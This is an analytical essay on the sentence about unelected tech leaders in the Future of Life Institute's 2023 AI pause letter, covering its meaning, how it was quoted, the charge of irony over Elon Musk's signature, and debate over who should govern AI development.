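# "Must Not Be Delegated to Unelected Tech Leaders": A Sentence in the 2023 AI Pause Letter

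## What the sentence says, who wrote it and how it was quoted

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest language model, about a week earlier. FLI is a nonprofit founded in 2014 and led by the physicist Max Tegmark. In the letter's second paragraph, FLI wrote: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." Several news outlets and magazines singled out the sentence. Some writers used it to criticize Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, SpaceX and (at the time) Twitter, who had signed the letter.

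### The letter and its requests

FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, presented the request as narrower than some readers had thought. FLI was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market, and it thought that only a very small pool of actors could train the models the pause would cover. The letter had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4", and FLI now suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy, so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold.

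During the six months, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. FLI also asked AI developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarking, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It conceded in the FAQ that all this would take longer than six months.

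The letter became public on Tuesday 28 March, sooner than FLI had planned, because people shared the embargoed text on social media. By that night more than 1,100 people had signed, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on a news site for philosophers. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* lists impostors among the early signatories, posing as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun. FLI cleaned up the list and held new names back while it checked them.

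A PDF that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made on 5 May 2023 gives 27,565 signatures. FLI's first-anniversary post, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), put the figure at more than 30,000, and the letter's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. Nearly nine in ten of those 31,810 signatures therefore arrived in the first six weeks. In its FAQ, FLI vouched only for the names at the top of the list, so the totals are somewhat less reliable than the list of prominent signatories.

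### Which decisions?

FLI opens the second paragraph with a factual claim, that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper on early experiments with the model, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. If that is so, FLI continues, "we must ask ourselves" four things:

- whether to "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth";
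- whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones";
- whether to develop nonhuman minds that might in time "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us";
- whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

The sentence about tech leaders comes directly after the four questions, so "such" can only refer to decisions that answer them. It could also be read a little more loosely, to mean decisions about as large as these four. Neither reading covers every decision about AI. FLI was not objecting to an executive setting the price of a chatbot subscription or choosing the next language the chatbot will support.

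None of the four would be decided all at once. If all the jobs are automated, for example, it will happen through a long series of smaller choices to train a larger model, release it and sell it to employers. This is probably why FLI turns next to the development of powerful systems, which it would allow only once "we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. It wants more confidence when the possible effects are larger. It then cites OpenAI's remark that at some point it may be important to get independent review before training future systems, and adds, "That point is now." In context, "such decisions" plausibly includes training a system more powerful than GPT-4, because a lab could settle one of the big questions for everyone else by taking that step, but it is hard to stretch the phrase much further.

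Two prominent critics thought that most of the questions did not describe real choices. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and co-author of the first paper that FLI cites, was glad to see the question about propaganda but called the ones after it "unhinged #AIhype", in remarks that appear in National Review's *AI Apocalypticism Is a Thinly Veiled Fund-Raising Pitch*. If Bender is right, only one of the four decisions is real. She was not defending the executives, though, since the first harm she listed in place of "too powerful AI" was the concentration of power in the hands of people. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, dismissed the questions about jobs, nonhuman minds and loss of control as "nonsense", Vice reported. He granted that there were valid long-term concerns, but thought people kept using them to divert attention from present harms.

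### Delegated by whom, and who should decide instead?

To delegate a decision is to hand it to someone else while keeping authority over it, as when a minister delegates a matter to an official and can take it back. The word "delegated" therefore implies that authority over the four questions belongs to someone outside the tech companies. The sentence is passive and does not say who that is. The nearest candidate is the "we" of the questions, which seems to mean people in general. On that reading, the warning is for the public and its governments at least as much as for the executives.

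"Delegated" is a slightly odd verb for the situation in March 2023, because nobody had formally handed these questions to OpenAI or Google. The labs trained large models because they had the money and staff and no law stopped them. The verb fits only if a society that makes no rules has in effect delegated the decision. "Left to" would have been more literal but weaker, because it would not have implied that the labs were using a power that belongs to somebody else.

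In this sentence, FLI does not say who should decide instead of tech leaders. Elsewhere in the letter, it offers several candidates without ranking them. It asks the labs to pause voluntarily, and independent experts would help write the safety protocols and audit the results. If the labs do not pause, governments should impose a moratorium. FLI also calls for new regulatory authorities. It does not mention a legislature, a referendum or any other form of vote, and it refers to democracy only once, as something that AI will disrupt.

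The precedent that FLI chose in its FAQ supports the same reading. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, after biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, leading scientists and government experts prohibited certain experiments and designed rules for safe research. Such people are not normally elected either. The letter as a whole fits decisions by appointed regulators and outside scientists who answer to a government just as well as it fits decisions by elected politicians. It is natural to infer from "unelected" that elected politicians must make the decisions, but FLI did not write that.

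FLI has since come closer to saying who should decide. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This makes the public's agreement a condition, which the pause letter never explicitly did.

### Who wrote it

FLI wrote the sentence. According to its FAQ, its staff composed the letter in consultation with AI experts "such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and the heads of several NGOs that work on AI. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is scientific director of Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The other signatories "only found out about the letter when asked to sign". FLI does not name Musk among the people it consulted, so by its account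 he signed a text that others had already finished.

This is FLI's account, and it does not cover who drafted which line. Other accounts agree with it. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* describes the letter as "initiated by" FLI and Bengio as a co-signatory. Altman said in April 2023 that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, which he denied, so the text was evidently revised at least once.

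A signature also does not show that the signatory agreed with every line. FLI wrote in the FAQ that not all signatories agreed "a hundred percent" and that it did not mind. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, signed and told Reuters that the letter was not perfect "but the spirit is right". Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed and then tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Neither singled out the sentence about tech leaders.

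Tegmark came closest to giving an official explanation of the sentence at a press conference on Wednesday 29 March. Vice reported him as saying that in the worst case humans gradually lose more and more control over civilization, and that the current risk is losing it to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies" who get an outsized influence. This differs slightly from the letter, which treats loss of control as one of the matters to be decided and tech leaders as the wrong people to decide it. In Tegmark's remark, the tech companies' influence is already a loss of control, an early, human form of the loss he fears from machines. He also referred to people in tech companies generally, not just their leaders, though he may only have been speaking loosely.

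At the same event, Bengio spoke of a dangerous concentration of power and of a conflict between "democratic values" and the way companies were developing these tools. He was more specific than the letter about who needed the six months, saying that governance bodies, including governments, would use the time to understand, audit and verify the systems. Vice's reporter complained that the two men had offered no concrete measures beyond the pause. That may be a fair criticism of the press conference, but not of the letter, which lists regulators, audits and liability rules.

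### How writers quoted it

The fullest quotation in an early news story is in Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023), which Time published on 29 March. Perrigo quoted all four questions and ended with the sentence, so readers could see what "such decisions" meant.

The same morning, Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, summarized the risks in his own words for Fortune and then reported the letter as saying that decisions about A.I. "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The quoted words are accurate, but Kahn's paraphrase before them replaces the letter's four very large questions with the whole field of AI. This produces a much more sweeping claim, that no executive should decide anything about AI. Kahn had just described misinformation, job losses and superintelligence, so a careful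 reader of the article might have inferred the narrower meaning, but someone who saw only that line could not have.

Two days later Fortune ran a second story, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023), which did the opposite. It printed the questions in full and paraphrased the sentence, saying that such decisions "shouldn't fall to unelected tech leaders". The reference is correct this time, but "delegated" has become "fall to". A decision can fall to someone without anybody having handed it over, so the paraphrase loses the suggestion that the authority belongs elsewhere. "Fall to" arguably describes the situation in 2023 better. The article's subject, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, is an unelected tech leader, and he had told the podcast *Hard Fork* that he saw no way to pause effectively "without getting governments involved".

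Other outlets reprinted the passage. The group blog Boing Boing ran the whole second paragraph on 29 March, and Daily Nous ran the whole letter without its references. National Review, a conservative magazine, printed the sentence with the four questions and read it as deference to elected lawmakers, though FLI had not said who should decide.

Some of the coverage left the sentence out. Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development*, also from 29 March, quotes the four questions before the sentence and the line after it, but not the sentence itself. Vice printed the last three questions and Tegmark's remark, but also omitted the sentence.

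The sentence continued to appear after the first week of news coverage. In August 2023 Ronan Farrow used it in *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule*, a profile for The New Yorker. In late November, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and taken him back, Marcus reworked the phrase in the title of an essay, *Critical national security questions should not be decided unilaterally by unelected tech leaders*. The essay does not mention the pause letter, so the evidence for a link is the similar wording and the fact that Marcus signed the letter. The changes are considerable. The title refers to national security instead of the letter's four questions, and it adds "unilaterally", which would let tech leaders take part in a decision as long as they did not make it alone.

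The examples from 2026 share the 2023 sentence's theme and some of its vocabulary but do not include the sentence itself. In February, Tegmark commented on an ultimatum from the US Department of War and objected to leaving people's rights and safety "at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He wanted lawmakers to write the protections into law, thus specifying who should decide, which the 2023 sentence had not done. In March, FLI's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* warned against concentrating power in "unaccountable institutions", where the 2023 letter had used the word "unelected".

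In May, more than 60 allies of President Trump, including former White House adviser Steve Bannon, wrote to him that America had not become great by letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public without safeguards or accountability. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes the line, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took the elites to be the chief executives of AI companies. "Unelected elites" is a stock phrase in American politics, so its likeness to FLI's sentence is not evidence that the drafters had that sentence in mind. They also proposed a far more specific remedy, with mandatory testing of potentially dangerous frontier systems and government approval before companies deploy them.

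## The charge of irony: Musk and other tech leaders signed the letter

Critics find it ironic that unelected tech leaders, Musk above all, signed a letter in which FLI warned against decisions by unelected tech leaders. *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule* (Farrow, 2023), a New Yorker profile of Musk that ends with the sentence, is the most prominent statement of this charge, and Farrow repeated the charge in a thread in 2026. People who find the signature ironic could mean that Musk was inconsistent, that he signed to slow down a rival, or that his money was behind the letter. The evidence for these claims and the replies to them differ a good deal.

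### Farrow's version

Farrow spends much of the profile showing how far the US government had come to depend on Musk, and most of his case has nothing to do with AI. In the autumn of 2022, SpaceX told the Pentagon that it would stop supplying Ukraine with internet access through its Starlink satellite terminals unless the Pentagon paid for the service, which the company said cost about $400 million a year. Colin Kahl, then an under-secretary of defense, had to phone Musk and ask for a few more weeks. SpaceX was also NASA's only way to launch astronauts from American soil. The Biden administration relaxed its push for a universal car-charging standard that Musk disliked, because Tesla had already built so many of the country's chargers. Several officials told Farrow that they treated Musk like "a sort of unelected official". When a podcast interviewer asked Musk whether he had more influence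 than the American government, he replied, "In some ways."

Farrow blames the government as well as Musk. He argues that Musk found his opportunities in areas the state had withdrawn from after decades of privatization. This is delegation by default, and FLI uses the word in the same loose sense in its sentence. Farrow's view supports a much stronger criticism than hypocrisy, which is that Musk was already the clearest example of what FLI was warning about and, in the month of the letter, was setting up a company that could give him the same sort of power over AI.

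Farrow also arranges the letter's text to suit his argument. He quotes three of the four questions in a passage about xAI and saves the fourth, about losing control of our civilization, for his last lines, where he puts it next to the sentence. By then he has made the question about losing control to Musk, who has come to shape parts of government and industry, whereas FLI was mainly worried about losing control to machines. This stretches the letter's meaning, though not much further than Tegmark did at his press conference.

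Farrow is wrong to say that Musk "and his fellow-entrepreneurs wrote" the line. By FLI's account, its staff wrote the letter, and Musk saw it only when they asked him to sign. A few paragraphs earlier, Farrow correctly says that Musk signed it along with dozens of tech leaders. The error makes his ending funnier than it should be, because writing a rule against oneself looks more foolish than signing a letter that contains one. But Musk did endorse the sentence by signing, so most of Farrow's point stands.

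### Other critics

Hardly anyone else seems to have used the sentence itself against Musk. According to Vice, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and co-author of the first paper FLI cites, instead called it "ironic" that FLI wanted to pause models more powerful than GPT-4 but ignored the problems with GPT-4 itself. She mentioned data theft and the badly paid African workers whose work had traumatized them.

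Per Axbom, who writes on digital ethics, came closer. In *Why that open letter urging an AI development pause is problematic*, he placed FLI in a network of "billionaire-driven technocrat fellowships" and asked how much power a small group of AI builders should have over everyone else. He suspected that powerful signatories would later use the letter to escape blame by saying they had tried. He did not quote the sentence about tech leaders, although FLI had expressed much the same worry about power in it.

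Some journalists reported both Musk's warning and the objection to relying on unelected tech leaders without remarking on the irony. Dazed's *Even Elon Musk thinks that AI is getting out of hand* opens by suggesting that a warning about technological folly is probably worth hearing if even Musk is giving it. Three paragraphs later, it says that "we can't rely on unelected tech leaders" for the answers.

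Similar language reappeared in early 2025, when Musk went to work for President Trump at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut federal spending. Tech Policy Press published a warning against relying on "unelected tech oligarchs who stand to gain from their government appointments". Harvard's Ash Center published an essay, tied to a forthcoming book called *Who Elected Big Tech?*, that compared Musk's moves with a colonial company's gradual takeover of government operations. These complaints were about what Musk was doing in government and would apply even if he had never signed the letter, so they are not really examples of the charge of irony.

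### Was Musk inconsistent?

Musk is one of the unelected tech leaders FLI's letter referred to, but that alone proves very little. People can support rules that would bind them, as when a landlord campaigns for rent control. An objection to tech leaders deciding these matters is arguably more credible when it comes from a tech leader, who would lose some power if it succeeded. Signing the letter was also different from making the decision, since Musk's signature did not stop any training runs and the letter asked governments to step in if the labs would not pause.

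This reply works only if Musk was willing to let the rule bind him, and there is some evidence that he was not. It comes partly from counterclaims that OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found in 2015, filed in April 2025 after he sued the company (OpenAI, 2025). According to the filing, Musk demanded in 2017 to be chief executive and majority shareholder of a planned for-profit arm, with sole initial control. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, objected in an email that this could lead to an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work.) Sutskever wrote that Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown in the negotiation "that absolute control is extremely important to you". OpenAI was Musk's competitor and opponent in court, but it was quoting an email from the time, and several people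 also told Farrow that Musk's lack of control had frustrated him. Musk could have changed his mind in the five and a half years before the letter.

The day after the letter came out, Fortune (2023) noted a different inconsistency: Musk had laid off Twitter's ethical AI team. The layoffs are some evidence of how much he cared about the effects of AI, but little evidence of who he thought should make decisions about it.

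At least once, Musk applied his own standard to himself. At the spring 2026 trial of his case against OpenAI, the company's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether operating an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said that it created some risk and conceded that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

The defense that signing is not deciding became much weaker in 2025. Through DOGE, an elected president had literally delegated public authority to an unelected tech leader, which nobody had done in March 2023. Most of this authority concerned federal staff and spending, not the letter's four questions, but it may have reached AI in at least one place. In *Letter from Blumenthal to xAI*, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2025) cited press reports that DOGE planned to dismiss as many as 500 people at the National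 Institute of Standards and Technology, including most of the staff of its AI Safety Institute. He told xAI that its business was "inextricably bound up" with Musk's government work. The reports do not show that Musk wanted the cuts for xAI's sake. If the reports were right, though, the owner of an AI lab helped decide how much expertise on AI safety the government would keep, which fits the charge far better than signing a letter does.

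### Was he trying to slow down a rival?

The accusation of self-interest is more serious. OpenAI makes it at length in its counterclaims, alleging that Musk "quietly" incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 and "noisily" backed the pause a few days later, and that the pause would have stalled OpenAI while Musk caught up. Farrow had already reported that Musk completed xAI's registrations in the same month as the letter and was recruiting from OpenAI and other competitors.

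Accounts differ slightly on whether Musk signed the letter before or after he incorporated the company. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live report from the trial, puts the signing shortly before the incorporation. OpenAI puts the incorporation first, and is probably right, because press coverage of Musk's deposition gives the same order. The difference hardly matters to the charge, since on either account Musk was preparing a competitor when he signed.

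The date when xAI began buying chips is less clear. One person with knowledge of the conversation told Farrow that Musk had contacted the leadership of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, in the same period, but Farrow gives no date for a purchase. News of the company was out by 14 April, and Musk announced it himself on 12 July.

OpenAI is right about the direction of the effect. A pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have held back the labs that had already reached that level, while a newcomer could go on hiring, buying chips and training smaller models. But any pause at the frontier would do this, whoever signed the letter calling for it. Six months would also have been too short for xAI to catch up. It released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, more than seven months after the letter, and xAI's own published scores put it below GPT-4. I found no sign that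 xAI trained anything stronger than GPT-4 during the six months, so Musk kept to the terms of the pause, though possibly only because xAI was not yet able to train such a model.

In a deposition that became public in February 2026, Musk denied signing the letter because of xAI. He said that he had signed because "it seemed like a good idea" and because he wanted people to prioritize AI safety. PoweredByAI's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition* (2026) reports that the exchange came during questions about the letter. At the trial, Savitt asked why Musk had not disclosed xAI when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed.

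This was a weak answer, because readers weigh a warning differently if they know the person giving it is about to enter the same market, whether or not the warning is legally binding. The secrecy lasted only about two weeks after publication, but the letter was still news then.

Musk's best-known later comment on the letter came on 16 June 2023 at the VivaTech conference in France, where he said "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and explained that he had wanted to state his view for the record. *Elon Musk ‘didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he also repeated his call for strong regulation. Critics can take the remark as an admission that the signature was for show. But if Musk expected the labs to carry on, he cannot have been counting on a pause to help xAI catch up. His pessimism was not unusual. Six months after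 the letter, Tegmark said he had not expected it to stop the companies, because they were competing so hard. The remark does show that Musk risked very little by signing. He was backing a rule that he thought nobody would have to follow, so his signature is poor evidence that he would have followed it himself.

Savitt's questions at the trial suggested that Musk worried most about safety when other people were in control, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Altman had similarly told Farrow in 2023 that Musk badly wanted the world to be saved but insisted on saving it himself. Both men had OpenAI's interests to defend, and the pattern they describe is also compatible with real fear. Someone who believed that AI was extremely dangerous, and that only he was fit to handle it, might well sign the letter and start a lab in the same month. That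 would clear Musk of cynicism, but his actions would still conflict with the sentence, because FLI made no exception for well-meaning tech leaders.

### Did his money lie behind the letter?

Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, eight years before the letter, according to Vice. Some news stories in 2023 overstated the connection. The Blaze's *Elon Musk, tech experts urge AI labs to pump the brakes* describes FLI as "primarily funded by the Musk foundation", citing the European Union's transparency register. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also called the Musk Foundation the primary donor at first, but was later corrected to say that the foundation was "a major, not the primary donor".

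A major donor can influence an organization without asking for anything, so reporters reasonably mentioned the money. But the donation is not evidence that Musk shaped the sentence. FLI does not list him among the people it consulted, and it would be odd for a donor to order a line that his critics could easily use against him. However, many readers in March 2023 probably took "tech leaders" to mean people like Altman and Pichai, and Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, might not have minded that.

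### Who else signed

The list of signatories was long and mixed, though Musk's name led the headlines. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in its FAQ that over 1,800 CEOs and over 1,500 professors had signed. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Reuters's count of just over 1,800 signatures in total on the day FLI published the FAQ. FLI may have included names it had not yet checked and posted, or it may have updated the numbers later, since it called the FAQ a live document.

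If the proportions are roughly right, more business leaders than professors signed a letter that objects to decisions by tech leaders, which supports the charge of irony. But "CEO" covers anyone who runs a company of any size in any industry, so we can't tell from FLI's figure how many were tech leaders. Farrow's term "fellow-entrepreneurs" also fits the professors poorly. Boing Boing (2023) hinted that AI threatened the position of some established tech companies, but added that it was "only fair" to mention the researchers, engineers and academics who had also signed.

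More importantly, very few of the famous signatories could have made the decisions in question. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp were not known for running AI labs. Mostaque did run one, Stability AI, and promoted it as a more open alternative to OpenAI, so the suspicion of self-interest applies to him at least as much as to Musk. Vice found that some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had signed, possibly against their employers' interests, and that nobody from OpenAI had.

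In March 2023 Musk was not yet among the few actors who could train a model stronger than GPT-4. He was an unelected tech leader in the ordinary sense, but he was not yet in a position to settle the letter's four big questions, so the irony of his signing it was mild.

### Musk as the head of an AI lab

Musk joined that small pool soon afterwards, competing in the race that FLI had wanted to pause. xAI built a supercomputer called Colossus in three months with 100,000 Nvidia chips, some of which Musk had diverted from Tesla, according to OpenAI's filing. By the spring of 2025, xAI had acquired X, formerly Twitter, and valued itself at $80 billion.

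Musk struggled in the race. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that in March 2026, a month after xAI merged with SpaceX, he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was starting again from the foundations. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in July he conceded that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's best. SpaceX then paid $60 billion for Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays an account from five anonymous insiders in which Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind". But that same month he was still explaining why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not follow his reason.

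On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman agreed, and Musk posted "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Days earlier, an Anthropic employee had resigned and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

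Musk was behind when he supported a slowdown, as he had been in 2023, so the same suspicion of his motives is possible, but it explains less this time. The proposal came from the company he had ranked first two months earlier, and everyone knew that he owned a competing lab. His interests had also become more complicated. By November, SpaceX was renting data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Musk had reportedly renamed his AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). A slowdown that reduced his rivals' demand for computing power could now cost him business.

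## Whether being unelected is the right objection

Even if no tech leader had signed the pause letter, it would be unclear whether FLI was right to object that tech leaders are unelected. Judges and central bankers are also unelected, as are the outside experts whom FLI wanted to audit the safety protocols it called for. Most people who defend the sentence, or something close to it, have a narrower complaint than the lack of a vote. Some critics think FLI trusted governments too much, while Axbom thinks it left out the people AI was already harming.

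### Concentrated power and unilateral decisions

On his website, Bengio expanded on the conflict with democratic values that he had mentioned at FLI's press conference. His post *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* defines democracy as "power to the people" and treats concentrated power as its opposite, whether it lies with "a few individuals, a few companies, or a few countries". Power can be concentrated in elected hands too, so a president with sole control of the strongest AI system would presumably also worry him. In a later argument, summarized in Democracy Digest's *How democracy can defend humanity against AI’s catastrophic outcomes*, he says that everyone must have a voice and that this takes checks and balances. The precedents he cites for regulating AI are the rules for chemicals, aviation, drugs and cars, which appointed agencies mostly enforce under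 laws that legislatures have passed.

Marcus is closer to FLI's wording. In his late 2023 essay, he gives three examples of tech leaders deciding matters that he thinks belong to the public or the state.

The first is Meta's open release of Llama 2, a language model that outsiders could download and run themselves. LeCun had written that interest in the previous version convinced "the Meta leadership" that the benefits would far outweigh the risks. Marcus accepted that reasonable people disagree about open release, but he wanted a careful public discussion first because someone might use an open model to design a bioweapon. Meta cannot recall a model once other people have copies, so its executives had in effect decided for everyone.

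His next example is OpenAI's partnership with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The New York Times had reported that the CIA and other American agencies were warning about G42's work with Chinese companies, including Huawei. Marcus complained that Big Tech was "calling the shots" instead of the US government. Government officials could read classified reports that OpenAI's executives may never have seen, which is a good reason to prefer the government here but has little to do with elections.

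Finally, Musk seems to have refused to let Ukraine use Starlink around Crimea when, in Marcus's view, Ukraine could have struck a huge blow against Russia. Marcus admits that the details are murky. Private citizens have a weaker claim to make decisions about war than about anything else, so this is Marcus's best example of the principle, but it does not involve AI.

In each case, Marcus objects that a company acted alone on something that affected many other people, who had no way to contest it. Electing Meta's chief executive would not have helped much, but a law on open release might have, as might an export official with the power to stop the G42 deal. "Unilaterally", the word he added to FLI's phrase, is therefore more central to his argument than "unelected".

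### Competence, capture and the people left out

Someone can share FLI's fear of powerful AI and still reject the sentence. Elections reward popularity, and few legislators could explain how a language model works, while the heads of the labs at least understand what they are building. A competent person whom nobody elected may well be safer than an elected one who doesn't understand the technology. On this view, a government moratorium makes matters worse because it gives officials a large, vague power that they may use clumsily or corruptly. It can also be easier to argue with an executive who is about to make a decision than to find the official in a large bureaucracy who could change one.

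This is a serious argument about technical questions, such as whether a particular system is safe to train, but it is much weaker for the four questions in the letter. Knowing how to train a model does not qualify anyone to decide whether other people should keep their jobs. Officials can also hire experts. Elections are useful more for removing bad leaders than for choosing wise ones, and the public cannot vote out the head of a lab. Those who distrust government still have a point about moratoriums, since FLI did not say what would limit one or who would end it.

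National Review took nearly the opposite view of the sentence itself. It called the deference to lawmakers "long-overdue" because the tech industry had for years been taking quasi-governmental powers for itself. But it thought FLI was using the deference to ask for public money. Two of the letter's seven measures are requests for funding or well-resourced institutions. That does not make the sentence insincere, since anyone who wants public bodies to make these decisions has to want those bodies funded. The article argues more convincingly that new regulators are especially prone to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to police it. If that happened, tech leaders would again be making the decisions, but less visibly.

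Axbom wanted more democracy than FLI had offered. He objected that FLI had decided on a six-month pause in advance, without listening to the people AI was already harming, such as the workers in Kenya who filter harmful content to train it. He also asked which governments FLI meant, since AI affects most countries and few have any say in its development. This is a problem for using election as the test, because even if Congress made every decision about American AI labs, most of the people affected would have no vote for Congress. FLI wrote in its FAQ that "all concerned stakeholders" should be able to contribute, but the letter gives them no way to do so.

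### The labs would move first

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposes a remedy that fits badly with the sentence. It asks the labs to pause before it turns to governments, so the first decision stays with the people who run the labs. FLI wants governments to step in only if a pause "cannot be enacted quickly", and does not say who would judge that. If the labs had all agreed, they could have stopped, written the safety protocols with outside experts and started again without any elected official's approval, although FLI did want them to work with policymakers on regulation at the same time.

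The best defense of this plan is that pausing leaves the letter's four questions for others to answer. A lab can resume after six months, but training and releasing a far stronger model may have effects nobody can undo. There is also a practical reason to ask the labs first. The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other, which a joint public commitment would relieve. Bengio likewise suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation, because less cautious companies had gained an advantage since ChatGPT.

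This defense works for the pause, but not for the protocols. FLI wanted the protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and whoever decides what counts as reasonable doubt also decides how much risk everyone else must bear. The outside experts who would have shared in that decision are also unelected. FLI also doesn't say who would decide, after six months, whether training should resume. Delay can also do harm, for instance by holding up a useful medicine, although six months is a short wait.

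In 2026 some labs began to build something like the arrangement FLI had described. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies say they modeled it on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory body. Austin replies that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the new authority has no such overseer. The 2023 protocols would have had the same problem unless governments oversaw them.

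### Elected, accountable or approved

A decision can be democratic in more than one way. Elected politicians can make it themselves, as when a legislature passes a law. An appointed official can make it while answering to elected politicians, who can dismiss the official or change the law. Drug regulation works roughly this way. The public can also approve a decision directly, through a referendum or perhaps a citizens' assembly. The heads of AI labs met none of these standards in March 2023, so FLI could write "unelected" without choosing between them, but later events have made that choice necessary.

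On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Officials who answer to an elected president made the final decision, which should have satisfied anyone whose only complaint was that tech leaders are unelected. But the officials relied on export controls, and Congress had not voted for a licensing system for AI models. People who want lawmakers to debate the rules openly before officials apply them have good reason to dislike both this arrangement and the earlier one, in which tech leaders decided.

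Austin objects that "nobody elected Altman" to decide how much harm the world should accept in return for AI's benefits, but also that officials are making similar decisions in private meetings. Austin's test is whether governance is representative, transparent and accountable. An election helps make governance representative but doesn't guarantee that it will be transparent or accountable.

Austin also describes an awkward case for FLI, in which President Trump warned the leading AI companies in 2026 that slowing down could bring "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" to bear on them. In 2023 FLI had imagined governments stepping in because the labs would not stop, but here an elected president was warning unelected executives against even slowing down. If being elected were enough, the executives should have obeyed him, and FLI should have told them to.

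### FLI's later wording

FLI did not tell them to. On 28 September 2026 its policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. By then, FLI had been moving away from using election as the test for at least a year.

FLI's 2025 superintelligence statement requires both scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in" before a prohibition ends. Read literally, this would stop an elected government from allowing superintelligence against the public's wishes, and an enthusiastic public from overruling the scientists. FLI does not define buy-in or say which country's public must give it. FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre complained that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK" and added, "We did" (Harrison Dupré, *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*). FLI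 had surveyed 2,000 adults in the United States. It still looked to the state for enforcement. Tegmark told O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, that he wanted to stigmatize the race until "the U.S. government just steps in".

In February 2026, just after Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the Department of War, the Future of Life Institute published *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026). In it, Tegmark commends Anthropic and OpenAI for insisting on meaningful human control over killing and for opposing mass surveillance of US citizens. He thus took the side of unelected executives against a department of an elected government. He still wanted a law, since a company can change its internal policy whenever it likes.

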